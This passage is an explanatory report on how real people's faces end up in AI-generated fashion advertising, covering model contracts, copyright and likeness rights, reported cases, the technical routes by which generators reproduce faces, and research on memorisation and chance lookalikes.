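# Real People's Faces in AI-Generated Advertising: How They Get There and Who Is Liable

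## How an advertisement gets its face, and who has rights in it

Image generators, AI systems that make or alter pictures, now produce much of the imagery that large online fashion retailers show their customers. Some of the people in these pictures look like real people who never agreed to appear in them. In February 2026, a friend sent Melanie Kieback, a model and photographer from Berlin, an AI-generated advertisement for a fashion brand in which the model looked like her. The Daily Dot reported in *This is insane* that she made a TikTok video comparing the advertisement with photographs of herself from 2023, pointing to the freckles, the eyebrows and a small bump on the nose. The clothes also matched, down to the grey jeans and black boots, according to TVOvermind's *Model Calls Out Fashion Brand For Plagiarizing Her Likeness With AI Photos*. Kieback did not name the brand, and she could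 not show from the resemblance how the picture had been made.

Whether someone in her position has a claim, and against whom, depends on which pictures went into the image generator, who chose them, and what she signed when she posed. The advertisement alone doesn't show these facts. What she signed is the easiest to explain, because it goes back to the ordinary photo shoot.

### The contracts behind an ordinary shoot

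The advertiser, usually a brand, pays for the shoot. It often hires an agency to plan the campaign and book everyone else. The photographer signs with the agency or the advertiser, and that contract sets out what the client may do with the pictures. For example, the client may be allowed to run them on billboards in one country for a year, or may own them outright.

A model has a contract with a model agency, which finds her work, negotiates the fee and keeps a commission. The client books her through the agency, and the client and agency agree where, for how long and in which media the pictures may run. The model gives her own permission in a model release, a contract that allows stated uses of pictures of her. In many bookings the agency signs for her, so models often never see the client contract that governs their pictures.

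Many advertisements use stock photographs instead of a shoot of their own. Photographers supply pictures, together with signed releases, to a stock library, a company that licenses ready-made photographs. The advertiser pays the library and has no dealings with the model, who may not learn what she is advertising until she sees the advertisement.

A publisher or online platform sells the space at the end of the chain. It has normally met none of these people, so it relies on the advertiser's promise that the advertiser has cleared the picture. The advertiser relies on its agency, and the agency relies on the photographer or the library.

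### Two rights in one photograph

At least two separate rights apply to a photograph of a model, and most disputes over generated faces depend on the difference between them.

Copyright is the right to control copying of the photograph. The photographer usually owns it, unless the photographer is an employee or a written contract transfers it to the client. It covers what the photographer contributed, such as the framing, lighting and choice of moment, but not the model's face.

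A different body of law protects a person's likeness, meaning the features by which others can recognise them, above all the face. In the United States, this protection comes mainly from state law and is called the right of publicity, the right to control the commercial use of one's name and likeness. In Germany, where Kieback lives, a statute dating from 1907 generally forbids publishing a person's portrait without their consent. Details vary considerably from place to place, but the right usually belongs to the person in the picture, regardless of who took it.

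An advertiser needs separate permission to use a photograph and to use the face of the person in it. An advertiser that buys a photograph and its copyright still needs the model's release before it puts her face on a billboard. A model who agrees to a campaign cannot give the advertiser permission to copy the photographer's work.

With a camera the two permissions mostly travelled together, since nobody could use the face without using a photograph of it. Image generators separate them. Suppose a brand holds one campaign photograph and feeds it to a generator:

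| What the generator keeps | Copyright in the photograph | Right in the model's likeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scene and the body, with another person's face | At stake, because the photographer's picture is still there | Weak, unless people can still recognise her, for instance by a tattoo |
| The face, in a wholly new scene | Less clear: little of the photograph survives in the result, though someone had to copy it to feed it in | At stake |
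| The face and the scene, with new clothes | At stake | At stake |

In all these cases, the brand may well have permission to use the original photograph, and the dispute is then over whether that permission covers AI-generated replicas of what the photograph shows. The law firm Day Pitney considers this a question every brand now faces, and sees pending litigation as an early test of it. In the firm's view, being technically able to make a replica does not give a brand the legal right to do so.

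Brands have begun to ask for the wider permission in advance. For an October 2026 investigation, which Nagaland Post reprinted as *Fashion's AI era* (2026), Reuters interviewed 15 model-agency directors and reviewed more than a dozen confidential shoot contracts from brands including Diesel, Calvin Klein and L'Oréal. The proposed terms included a right to swap the model's face for another and a right to make a digital clone of her for no extra pay. The contracts were unsigned, so they show what brands want but don't establish what models have accepted.

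### How an image generator makes a picture

An image generator learns from training data, a very large collection of pictures with captions. In the most common design, the developer's software adds random noise to a picture and has the generator predict that noise, using the caption as a clue. The software then slightly adjusts the generator's internal numbers to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, those numbers link words to visual patterns, such as what freckles look like or how denim creases at the knee.

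The generator makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by a written request, a reference image (a picture the output is supposed to resemble), or both. The result is normally a new picture and not a collage of old ones, but the generator can only have learned faces from pictures of people. *How AI, Digital Doubles, and New Laws Are Rewriting Fashion and Beauty*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, lists fashion photography, runway pictures, influencers' posts, scraped social media and shop catalogues among the training data of fashion tools. A fashion model who has done a few years of catalogue work may well be in such data, and nothing in the training process requires anyone to tell her.

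(Engineers also call these systems "models", which is unhelpful in a trade where models are people.)

### What drops out of the shoot, and what that saves

Researchers at the University of St.Gallen describe production without a studio or travel budget, and sometimes without real people in front of the camera. Retailers vary widely in how much of the shoot they replace, and some advertisers use no real people at all. Zara keeps the model and generates new images of her in other outfits, according to Reuters' *Zara, H&M Use AI Clones to Reduce Photo Shoots* (2025), while H&M has made clones of models for its marketing. One model told the trade publication FashionUnited about faces that appeared on other bodies after the shoot.

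Advertisers use AI-generated models to save money and, almost as much, time. Reuters' *Fashion's AI era* (2026) puts the saving at 90% or more compared with a shoot using human models. Individual retailers give similar figures. An in-house studio at ABOUT YOU, a fashion shop in the Zalando group, generated more than 80,000 outfits in 30 days at production costs about 90% lower, according to ICTbusiness's *AI Is Reshaping Zalando From Within*. These figures come from companies that stand to gain from them, and they describe high-volume shop imagery, where a conventional shoot means photographing thousands of garments. Simon Chambers, director of the London model agency Storm Management, told Africanews (2025) that he could see AI cutting costs at the lower end of the market but that nothing could substitute for the real thing at the top.

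Zalando, a Berlin company and one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, gives the clearest figure for scale. Zalando (2026) reported in May that AI generates 90% of its on-site marketing content, a separate figure from the 90% cost saving. The content figure covers banners, trend features, campaign pictures and teasers on the company's site and app. It excludes product pages, advertising outside Zalando, and big campaigns with human stars, such as the one with the actress Lily Collins. Zalando's older figure of about 70%, for the last quarter of 2024, counted only editorial campaign assets, so it is not directly comparable with the newer one. The company says a production cycle now takes a few days, down from six to eight weeks.

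Reuters found that Mango already uses AI-generated people at scale, whereas Moncler tried a generated campaign in 2023 and says it does not use generated people now. The Canadian luxury retailer Ssense laid off most of its visual production department, including photographers, retouchers and make-up artists, as it moved towards generated product pictures, according to IADS's *Ssense lays off visual department staff to replace them with AI* (2026). Model agencies told Reuters that bookings were falling.

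The contracts change along with the budget. The brand's own staff or a specialist AI studio replaces the photographer, and the company that supplies the image generator adds its own terms of service. If nobody poses, there is no model agency and no release. The old process provided a safeguard almost by accident, because someone had to get a signature from the person being photographed. With a wholly generated face, there is nobody to ask for consent, so there is no obvious point at which anyone would consider whose face it might be.

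Image generators can invent a seam or a pocket that the real garment lacks. Zalando (2026) explained in August that it is building software to catch such errors by comparing each generated picture with the original product photographs and flagging differences in colour, construction and brand marks. The company describes no similar check on the faces in the pictures.

### Replicas, lookalikes and synthetic performers

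Generated people in advertisements fall into three kinds, and the differences lie mostly in what the makers meant to do.

A digital replica is a generated depiction meant to show a particular real person. The German company Gold GmbH describes in its case study *Ken* how it made one with the Hamburg model agency Procast. It trained a generator on photographs of one of the agency's models in all kinds of situations, so that it could place him in new pictures with a consistent face. Zalando has also piloted detailed 3D replicas of real models. The term covers depictions made without the person's consent too. New York now bars model management companies from creating or altering a model's digital replica "without clear written consent", as Foley & Lardner (2026) noted.

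A generated lookalike is a generated person who resembles a real one, whether or not anyone intended it. Judging by Kieback's video, the woman in the advertisement is a lookalike. If someone meant to depict Kieback, the picture would also be a digital replica.

A synthetic performer is a generated person who is not meant to depict a real one. The best-known example appeared in the August 2025 issue of *Vogue*, in an advertisement for the fashion brand Guess. It was the first time an AI-generated person had appeared in the magazine, according to the BBC's *Does this look like a real woman?*, though *Vogue* said this was not an editorial decision. Paul Marciano, a co-founder of Guess, had approached Seraphinne Vallora, a London AI marketing studio, on Instagram. The studio showed him drafts of ten women, and he picked a blonde and a brunette for it to develop.

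In PC Gamer's *She's unreal*, the studio's founders said that they still need a reference shoot with a human photographer and model, so that the generator can learn how the clothes look when worn. The whole process can take a month and cost a client in the low six figures, far beyond a typical web shop's budget. A real model therefore posed for an advertisement that does not show her, and her contract presumably had to allow for that. The magazine's writer also thought that the woman in the advertisement looked "halfway between Margot Robbie and Emily Ratajkowski". That is one journalist's impression and not evidence that the studio copied either woman, but it shows that a viewer can associate an invented face with real people.

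### Three ways in for a real face

A real person's face can reach a generated advertisement by any of these routes:

- Someone reworks a photograph that they had a licence to use. A New York model alleges in a lawsuit that a fashion retailer did this to the plain studio pictures she had posed for, as Schonauer (2026) reported in *State of the Art*.
- Someone chooses a person and has the generator copy the face from pictures, with or without a licence for them.
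- Nobody chooses anyone, and the generated face resembles a real person anyway, because of the training data or by chance.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which route a face took into an advertisement, and the people who know may have reasons to name the most innocent one. In April 2025 the content creator Arielle Lorre accused the skincare brand Skaind of running an Instagram advertisement with an AI-generated video of her. According to TVOvermind, the company apologised and said its marketing team had got the material from an AI platform without realising it showed a recognised person. Lorre did not accept this. She said the video also imitated the design of her podcast and included photographs of her boyfriend, which a request for a generic woman would be unlikely to produce.

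## How image generators reproduce a chosen person

An image generator can depict a particular person only if it has received information about that person's face. A user can upload a photograph, train the generator further on a set of photographs, or type the person's name, if it appeared with enough pictures of them in the training data. The resemblance varies widely, and researchers measure it with face recognition tools.

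### Measuring whether a face is still the same

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a face embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for pictures of the same person. Most of the studies below use ArcFace, whose embeddings have 512 numbers, none of which stands for the nose or the eyes. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that ArcFace's developers trained it to produce similar embeddings for pictures of one person and very different embeddings for pictures of different people.

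Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of list a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

Suppose, in an invented example with three numbers instead of 512, that a photograph of a model gives the list (2, 1, 2), a generated picture gives (1, 2, 2), and a photograph of a stranger gives (−2, 1, 2). The squares in each list add up to 9, so each list has length √9 = 3, and the bottom of the fraction is 3×3 = 9. For the model and the generated picture, the top is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For the model and the stranger, the top is 2×(−2) + 1×1 + 2×2 = 1, so the similarity is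 1/9, or about 0.11.

Two real photographs of the same person usually score well below 1, because light, angle and age all change the list. A score of 0.6 does not mean that the image preserves 60% of the face. Face-matching software checks the score against a threshold set by its operator.

Embedding scores also track human judgement better for some groups than for others. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores with crowd workers' ratings of how closely generated faces resembled photographs of 100 celebrities. The correlation was 0.56 overall, 0.74 for White celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities. It was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women.

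### Editing a photograph

The simplest method uses a photograph and a written instruction, such as "put this woman on a beach", to show the same person in a new setting. The generator uses the photograph as a guide while it removes noise, and it typically redraws the whole picture, including the parts it wasn't asked to change. Francheska Pujols, a New York model who is suing the retailer Rainbow, alleges that the company did this with pictures of her taken against a plain white background, as PetaPixel reported in *Model Sues Fashion Brand After it AI-Generated Pictures of Her* (2026).

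The generator redraws the face, so the result can look less like the person. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) is the largest test of this, covering about a million images from six editing systems. The researchers took roughly 500 photographs from each of two celebrity collections and edited each one four times in a row, applying each instruction to the previous result. The instructions changed hair, added hats or glasses, or turned the head. After every edit, they compared the face with other photographs of the same celebrity and kept the highest similarity score. They then averaged the percentage by which the four scores fell below the original photograph's score. If the original scored 0.90 and the four edited pictures averaged 0.63, the drop would be 30%.

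The table gives the average drops for one of the two collections, CelebSET. Lower numbers mean that the editor kept the face better.

| Editing system | Hair edits | Head-pose edits | All edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 17% | 23% | 22% |
| Flux Kontext-Pro | 21% | 29% | 26% |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | 19% | 46% | 28% |
| Bagel-Edit | 18% | 56% | 31% |
| Qwen-Edit | 47% | 39% | 45% |
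| Flux-Dev | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Most of the systems did worst on pose, which is unsurprising because turning a head means inventing a side of the face that the photograph does not show. This is a problem for fashion, where a new pose is often the point of the edit. The pose figures probably overstate the loss of likeness, though. The researchers kept only starting photographs that scored above 0.85 against another picture of the same celebrity (above 0.95 in the other collection). Scores that high usually need a nearly identical photograph, so turning the head would lower the score even if the system reproduced the face perfectly.

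The editors also made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. When asked for a bob cut, for example, several also turned the hair brown. All six made more of these changes when editing older people and men, especially dark-skinned men.

These systems are already a little old, and newer editors may well preserve faces better. Nair and colleagues used the first Nano Banana, whereas *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), a study of previews for cosmetic surgery, tested the newer GPT Image 2.6, Nano Banana 2.1, Seedream 5.0 Pro and FLUX 3.

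The wording of a request can also make the generated face less like the original. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) reports a similarity of only 0.39 between original and edited faces for a GPT-based commercial editor. The editor changed the structure of the face to suit the request, for instance by making it more symmetrical when the user wanted a "professional" picture. The paper's own method, which hides part of the face from the editor, scored 0.77. Advertisers routinely ask for polished pictures, so such changes are likely to be common in their work.

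Some of the drift may come from the editors' training data. *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) examined portraits in GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M, a published collection of before-and-after pictures, and found an average similarity of 0.30 between the two faces in a pair. In one pair, the woman's apparent ethnicity had changed. UnicEdit-10M is a competing collection, so its makers had a reason to look for such faults. An editor trained on pairs like these can learn to change the face while making the requested edit.

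### One face kept, changed and partly erased

A single edit can change several of a person's features and still leave them recognisable. Elii Emeghebo, a Nigerian-Australian model, had posed for the Australian menswear retailer Peter Jackson. Walking past its shop in Pitt Street, Sydney, he saw in the window a man he described to his agent as his "white twin". According to AfroTech, he told ABC News Breakfast that the picture had a reshaped nose, altered eyebrows and eyes, and much lighter skin and eye colour. He recognised himself and was upset by the changes.

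The company Peter Jackson acknowledged using "AI-assisted tools" that produced a "substantially transformed image" of Emeghebo. It categorically denied doing so because of his race, colour or ethnic origin, and denied any intentional discrimination. *Australian Model Accuses Brand Of Using AI To "Whitewash" His Image* (Katsha, 2026) reports that Emeghebo also says the company owes him money because his contract covered only its digital channels. The company replied that it had paid him in full for the shoot and had used his unaltered pictures in line with their agreement. That reply leaves open whether the agreement covered the altered picture in the window.

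Emeghebo saw the picture about two years before he spoke publicly in 2026. He took the matter to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which handles discrimination complaints and is not a court, though some outlets call the case a lawsuit, including TheGrio in *Nigerian model files lawsuit against suit company that used AI* (Caldwell, 2026). Neither side has said publicly whether someone asked for lighter skin or the tool produced it unprompted. Nair and colleagues' results cannot settle this, because they counted unrequested changes to hair, hats, glasses and pose but not skin colour. Paloma Buhagiar Cole, a lawyer at the Young Workers Centre in Victoria who is helping Emeghebo, emphasises the later human decision: "Human beings chose to use those particular images."

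The retailer might not have caught the problem with a similarity score. ArcFace learns to ignore differences between photographs of the same person, such as lighting, so the score could stay fairly high even if a change of skin tone removed something the person regards as essential.

People sometimes don't recognise themselves in an AI-edited image. Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition called epidermolytic ichthyosis, found that an AI edit of a workplace photograph had smoothed away the visible signs of her condition. Tech Times UK quoted her reaction in the headline of its report, *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026). BBC Wales then tested several AI tools and found that they removed visible differences from pictures of people. Most beauty retouching makes similar changes on purpose, so it may be hard to tell whether such a change in a generated advertisement was intended.

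### Further training on pictures of one person

An edit starts from one picture and stays fairly close to it. An advertiser that wants the same person in hundreds of new scenes can instead fine-tune a generator, which means training it a little further on pictures of that person. Google researchers introduced the best-known version of this method, DreamBooth, in 2022. They showed that a handful of photographs was enough to link a person or object to a made-up word, so that later requests containing the word would produce the same subject in a new setting. Gold GmbH's replica of the Procast model works on the same principle.

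If the photographs all come from one shoot, the generator may learn the backdrop or the jacket as part of the person and repeat it in every picture. If fine-tuning goes on too long, the generator becomes rigid, and other people it draws can start to look like the subject. Successful fine-tuning keeps a face consistent across angles that a single reference picture would not show. Brands tend to have enough photographs for this, since an ordinary campaign yields dozens of the same model. Reuters found that the unsigned contracts it reviewed included a right to train AI on images of a model's body.

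Fine-tuning also produces adjustments that people can share, often in a small file that works with the same base generator. Thousands of people can then use one person's work without having any photographs of the subject. Civitai, a site for sharing such files that is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, hosted many user-made files depicting real people until it banned them in 2025. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company attributed the ban partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe, and it was also under pressure from payment processors. The outlet's reporting had focused on sexual images made without consent, not on advertising, and it expected the ban to hamper the making of those images "at least temporarily".

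A ban on sharing files does not stop people from making their own, and by 2025 users of newer tools often did not need such a file.

### Reference images

An image generator can reproduce a person from a reference image without further training. Software encodes the person's face as numbers that guide the generator as it makes the new image.

An image generator normally follows numbers calculated from the words of the request, so it needs the face in a similar form. *Arc2Morph* (2026) describes one solution, Arc2Face, which converts the face embedding into the kind of numbers a word would produce and inserts them into a short fixed description of a person. The generator then draws a person with that identity much as it would draw a person with red hair.

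Early systems were add-ons that let existing generators work from a reference picture. IP-Adapter (2023) fed in a general description of the picture, and InstantID (2024) added a face embedding, so that one photograph could replace a fine-tuning run. Current commercial generators accept reference pictures directly, which has made the add-ons largely unnecessary for ordinary users. The same tool may now alter the photograph itself or take only the face from it, which makes editing and referencing harder to distinguish.

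Face embeddings keep what distinguishes one person from another across many photographs and drop much of the rest. *Expressively Controllable Talking Face Generation via Identity-Aware AU Conditioning and Neutral-Reference Debiasing* (2026) compared ArcFace with CLIP, a more general image encoder, as the source of identity for generated talking heads. Frames made with CLIP matched the real footage more closely, scoring 0.869 against 0.831 for ArcFace on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers attributed the difference to ArcFace discarding detail, which left the skin looking flat.

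People often recognise themselves by small marks. Melanie Kieback, for example, pointed to freckles and a bump on the nose. A generator steered only by a face embedding would be less likely to reproduce such marks than one working from a photograph. Their appearance in a generated image is therefore a reason to ask which pictures were used, but it falls well short of proof.

Comparing a generated face only with the reference photograph rewards copying. A generator can score almost perfectly by pasting in the reference face with the same expression and angle, even if the request called for a laughing woman in profile. *AnyPhoto* (2026) therefore also compares the generated face with a second, real photograph. The generator receives reference pictures of one to four people and a description of a real photograph of them that it has not seen. The main result is how closely each generated face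 matches the one in that photograph. The researchers also report how strongly the face leans towards the reference, as a measure of copying. A pasted face may also cause an advertiser trouble with the photographer, because it can carry over enough of the reference photograph for the photographer to object.

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI chatbot. For a short time, it let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and generate pictures of that person, using the account's photographs as reference images. Adults with public accounts were included by default and had to change a setting to opt out. Meta did not tell people when someone had made a picture of them, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*.

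Meta said the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people, but an ordinary advertisement with a stranger's face would be none of those. The talent agency CAA, whose clients include Tom Cruise and Charlize Theron, called for "clear, documented consent" and said artists should be able to prevent unauthorised endorsements. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users, not only its members, to opt out.

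Meta withdrew the feature three days after launch. According to The Next Web's *Meta killed its Muse Image AI feature three days after launch*, the company said it had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content this way, and conceded that the feature had "missed the mark". Users had been able to download the pictures they made. The law firm CMS noted in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether Meta would keep or delete existing pictures, even for people who opted out. The firm also observed that the technology was not very new. Anyone could already save a few photographs from a public account and upload them to another generator, so withdrawing the feature made this less convenient but still possible.

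### Swapping faces

Face swapping uses two pictures, one for the scene, body and clothes and another for the face. The software locates the face in the first picture, encodes the identity from the second, and generates a face with that identity but the expression, head angle and lighting of the first. It then blends the edges.

A basic face swap changes only the middle of the head. The hair, ears and often the jawline still belong to the person who posed, so the result can look like a mixture of two people. The join is easier to see when a hand covers the mouth, the head is in sharp profile, or the skin of the face and neck doesn't match. Some newer generators also redraw the surrounding area, which hides the join but introduces the kind of drift that affects ordinary edits.

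An advertiser can use a face swap to add a chosen person to an image or to remove the person who posed for it. Shereen Wu, a Taiwanese-American model, walked without pay in an October 2023 fashion show for the exposure. A few days later, she saw a video on the Instagram account of the designer, Michael Costello, in which a woman in one of his black dresses walked the runway as Wu had, but with the face of a White woman Wu did not recognise, according to The Star's *Rising concerns of AI use pushing human fashion models out* (2024). Without her face, the video did not give Wu the exposure she had worked for.

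### Writing a name

An image generator can produce a recognisable face of a famous person from just their name, without a photograph from the user, if its training data contained many pictures with that name in the caption. This is a form of memorisation.

Alper and colleagues tested how well image generators reproduce people with different levels of fame. They took 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, from global stars to obscure figures, had four generators make four pictures for each name, and compared the results with each person's Wikipedia photograph. More famous people came out more recognisably, with correlations between fame and likeness of 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the generator. The researchers also altered each name slightly, for instance changing Jodie Foster to "Jolie Fuster". Given a name it had not learned, a generator still produced a plausible face, apparently based on the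 sex and ethnic origin the name suggested.

The altered names let the researchers test whether a generator had memorised a face without needing a photograph of the person. If it had, four pictures generated from the same name would tend to resemble one another more than four invented faces would. By measuring this resemblance and comparing the faces with those produced for other names, they could tell real names from altered ones 79% of the time for the generator Stable Diffusion XL, and 90% of the time for the more famous half of the list. For the least famous tenth, the method did little better than guessing on any generator, as one would expect if the generators had never learned those faces. Most working fashion models are probably closer in fame to that group, so an advertiser who wanted a particular one would have to supply pictures.

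Generators also differ in how readily they reproduce a person from a name. For the actress Casey Wilson, pictures from the Stable Diffusion XL family averaged a similarity above 0.37 to her photograph, whereas pictures from the Flux family scored below 0.07 and showed a generic woman. Users have speculated that the makers of Flux removed names from the captions or rewrote them before training, though this is unconfirmed. If they did, Flux may still have learned from pictures of famous people, even though users could not request those faces by name.

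## Generated faces that resemble someone nobody chose

Retailers that want an anonymous face describe a type, such as a woman in her twenties with freckles, without naming anyone. The generated face can still resemble a real person because of the training data, by chance, or because somebody used that person's picture without saying so, perhaps not even to the brand. These causes leave somewhat different evidence.

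### Whose pictures the generators learned from

Most companies that sell image generators keep their training data secret. The best-documented collection is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It lists 5.85 billion pictures on the web with their accompanying text. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained its early versions on parts of LAION-5B.

Andy Baio (2022), in *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion's Image Generator*, traced where a sample of these pictures came from. Over a million came from Pinterest, where users collect pictures from all over the web. About 497,000 came from the stock library 123RF, 171,000 from Adobe Stock, and 244,000 from shops hosted by Shopify. LAION-Face, a subset of pictures with faces from an earlier LAION collection, contains 50 million of that collection's 400 million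 pictures, or one in eight, which gives an idea of how many such pictures show people.

A working model can appear in this material many times. A shop publishes her pictures, resellers copy them, and Pinterest users and bloggers copy them again. A stock photograph may appear on hundreds of unrelated websites. A model's face can therefore be much more common in the data than her fame would suggest, and it usually appears without her name.

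Some companies train on licensed pictures instead. Adobe says it trained its Firefly generator on Adobe Stock, openly licensed work and works out of copyright. Licensing changes the question of consent, but a generator can still learn a face from licensed pictures, and a stock library contains many pictures of the same people. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training pictures were made with AI tools, so Firefly could also have learned a real person's face from a generated picture.

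Every training picture adjusts the generator a little, so a face that appears in 500 pictures has far more influence than one that appears once. The captions determine which words in a prompt bring the face back. If they describe the clothes but not the person's name, the generator associates the face with the clothes.

Suppose that 1,000 training pictures have captions such as "woman in beige trench coat, white background", and one catalogue model appears in 200 of them. Someone typing a similar request would not know she existed, but a generator that reproduced its training data in exact proportion would show her in about one of every five pictures it made for that request. Real generators blend and smooth, so the effect is weaker, and often the generated face would only look slightly more like hers.

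### What the memorisation experiments found

The early experiments used generators that produced only faces. In *This Person (Probably) Exists*, Webster, Rabin, Simon and Jurie (2021) asked whether a generated face showed someone from the training data, even if it did not copy a particular photograph. They used face recognition to look for the same person in a different picture, and could often distinguish people who had been in the training data from people who had not. Even in a large and varied collection, a person who appeared too often was at risk of being reproduced in the generated faces.

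Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021) got a more mixed result in *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* They used five face-matching programs to compare faces generated by StyleGAN2 with its training pictures. Results from some programs indicated that identities had leaked into the generated faces, while results from others did not.

Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested a general-purpose generator, Stable Diffusion, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They took the 350,000 most often duplicated pictures in its training data and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, 175 million in all. If many of the 500 were nearly identical, the generator had probably memorised a training picture. They compared these suspicious results with the original pictures and found 109 near-copies. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person. One was a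 portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, whose name was in the caption.

That is about one near-copy for every 3,200 captions, under conditions that made copying as likely as possible. A retailer does not type the exact caption of a heavily duplicated picture. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested conditions a little closer to ordinary use. They gave Stable Diffusion random captions from a subset of its training data, and about 1.9% of the resulting pictures were strikingly similar to a training picture. They searched only 12 million of the more than two billion training pictures, so they will have missed some matches. Their measure also covered whole pictures, including backgrounds and objects, so it doesn't give a rate for faces.

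A user can get a specific person or character without naming them. Marcus and Southen (2024), in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, typed "videogame plumber" and got Nintendo's Mario. This works because the phrase describes a single character who appears in an enormous number of pictures. Very few real people have a description that exclusive, though film stars come closest. Qin Zijian, a Chinese producer whose company makes AI dramas, told the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊, 2026) that a lead character could start out as an invented person and take on a star's face halfway through production, at which point the platform's automated review would reject it. His company had an interest in presenting the resemblance as an accident, but his account fits what the experiments show about famous faces.

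Identity leakage also affects the generated faces that several research groups have offered as a substitute for real photographs in training face recognition software. Companies train this software on millions of photographs, mostly without the subjects' consent. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, compared six collections of these generated faces with the real photographs used to train their generators, and found samples in all six that leaked from the original data.

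*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin, Biroli and Mézard, 2025) explains why such copying is the exception in generators trained on billions of pictures. The researchers trained generators on small celebrity portraits and recorded when each one began to draw good new faces and when it began to reproduce its training pictures. Good new faces appeared after about the same amount of training however many pictures there were. Copying began later in proportion to the number of pictures, so ten times the pictures delayed it about tenfold. A developer with a huge collection can therefore stop training long before the generator starts copying in general. Duplicates partly undo this protection, because the generator is trained on a duplicated picture as often as it would be in a much smaller collection.

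In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth, Simoncelli and Mallat (2024) trained two generators on two sets of face photographs with no picture in common. With small sets, each generator reproduced its own photographs. With about 100,000 photographs in each set, the two generators produced nearly the same face when they started from the same noise. Because no photograph was in both sets, that face came from what faces have in common and not from one particular photograph.

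The closest evidence for current generators is the 2026 work by Alper and colleagues, which makes it unlikely that a generator can recall most working models by name. It doesn't settle what happens when the request contains no name, as with the trench coat. None of these experiments measured how often an ordinary catalogue request produces a recognisable real person. If a generator's training data is secret, outsiders could not check such a measurement against the original pictures.

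### Lookalikes by chance

Even a generator that had memorised nobody would produce lookalikes, and it is possible to estimate how many. The calculation needs a false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that face-matching software wrongly calls the same person. If f is that rate and N is the number of people a generated face is compared with, then

expected matches = N × f

probability of at least one match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

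The second formula works because the chance of not matching one person is 1 − f, and the face has to match none of the N people. With f at one in a million and 10,000 professional models, the expected number of matches is 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, and the probability of at least one is just under 1%. A catalogue with 500 different generated faces has 500 × 10,000 = 5 million pairs, so we would expect about five matches.

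| Generated faces | Real people compared | False match rate | Expected matches | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 models | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50 | 10,000 models | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 500 | 10,000 models | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 | 2,000 models of the same sex, age group and ethnicity | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 | 84 million people, roughly the population of Germany | 1 in 1,000,000 | 84 | nearly 100% |

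The last row is perhaps the most useful for an advertiser. At this threshold, every invented face matches dozens of people in a country the size of Germany. Nearly all of them will never see the advertisement or will think nothing of it. Fashion models are more likely to hear about a match, because they have followers and colleagues who know their faces and look at fashion advertisements.

The calculation assumes that generated faces are as varied as real ones, that every pair is equally likely to match, and that the pairs are independent. None of these assumptions is quite true. Generators tend to produce similar, rather average faces for the same request, so 500 pictures may contain far fewer than 500 distinct faces. If one of those recurring faces matches a human model, many of the pictures will match her.

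The most misleading assumption is that one false match rate applies to all pairs of faces. Software rarely confuses a young woman with an old man, so a rate measured on random pairs is too low for two women in their twenties of the same ethnicity, who are common in fashion advertising. The standard reference is the third part of the *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran 189 programs on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In most programs the rates were higher for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, and higher for women than for men, although a number of programs from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces.

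The software has improved since then, and NIST still reports rates separately by sex, age and region of birth in its continuing tests. The fourth row of the table uses a rate 100 times higher to show how much these differences can matter. At that rate, a catalogue of 500 such faces would produce about 100 matches, compared with five in the simple calculation. The real figure depends on the program and the threshold its operator sets.

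People also see likenesses that software does not. Joshi, Rigau and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Alike Humans Identified by Facial Recognition Algorithms Show Genetic Similarities*, tested 32 pairs of unrelated look-alikes collected by the photographer François Brunelle. All three facial recognition programs agreed that the two people looked alike in only half of the pairs. If friends and followers apply a looser standard than software, chance alone should produce more complaints than the table suggests.

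### Faces blended from a few people

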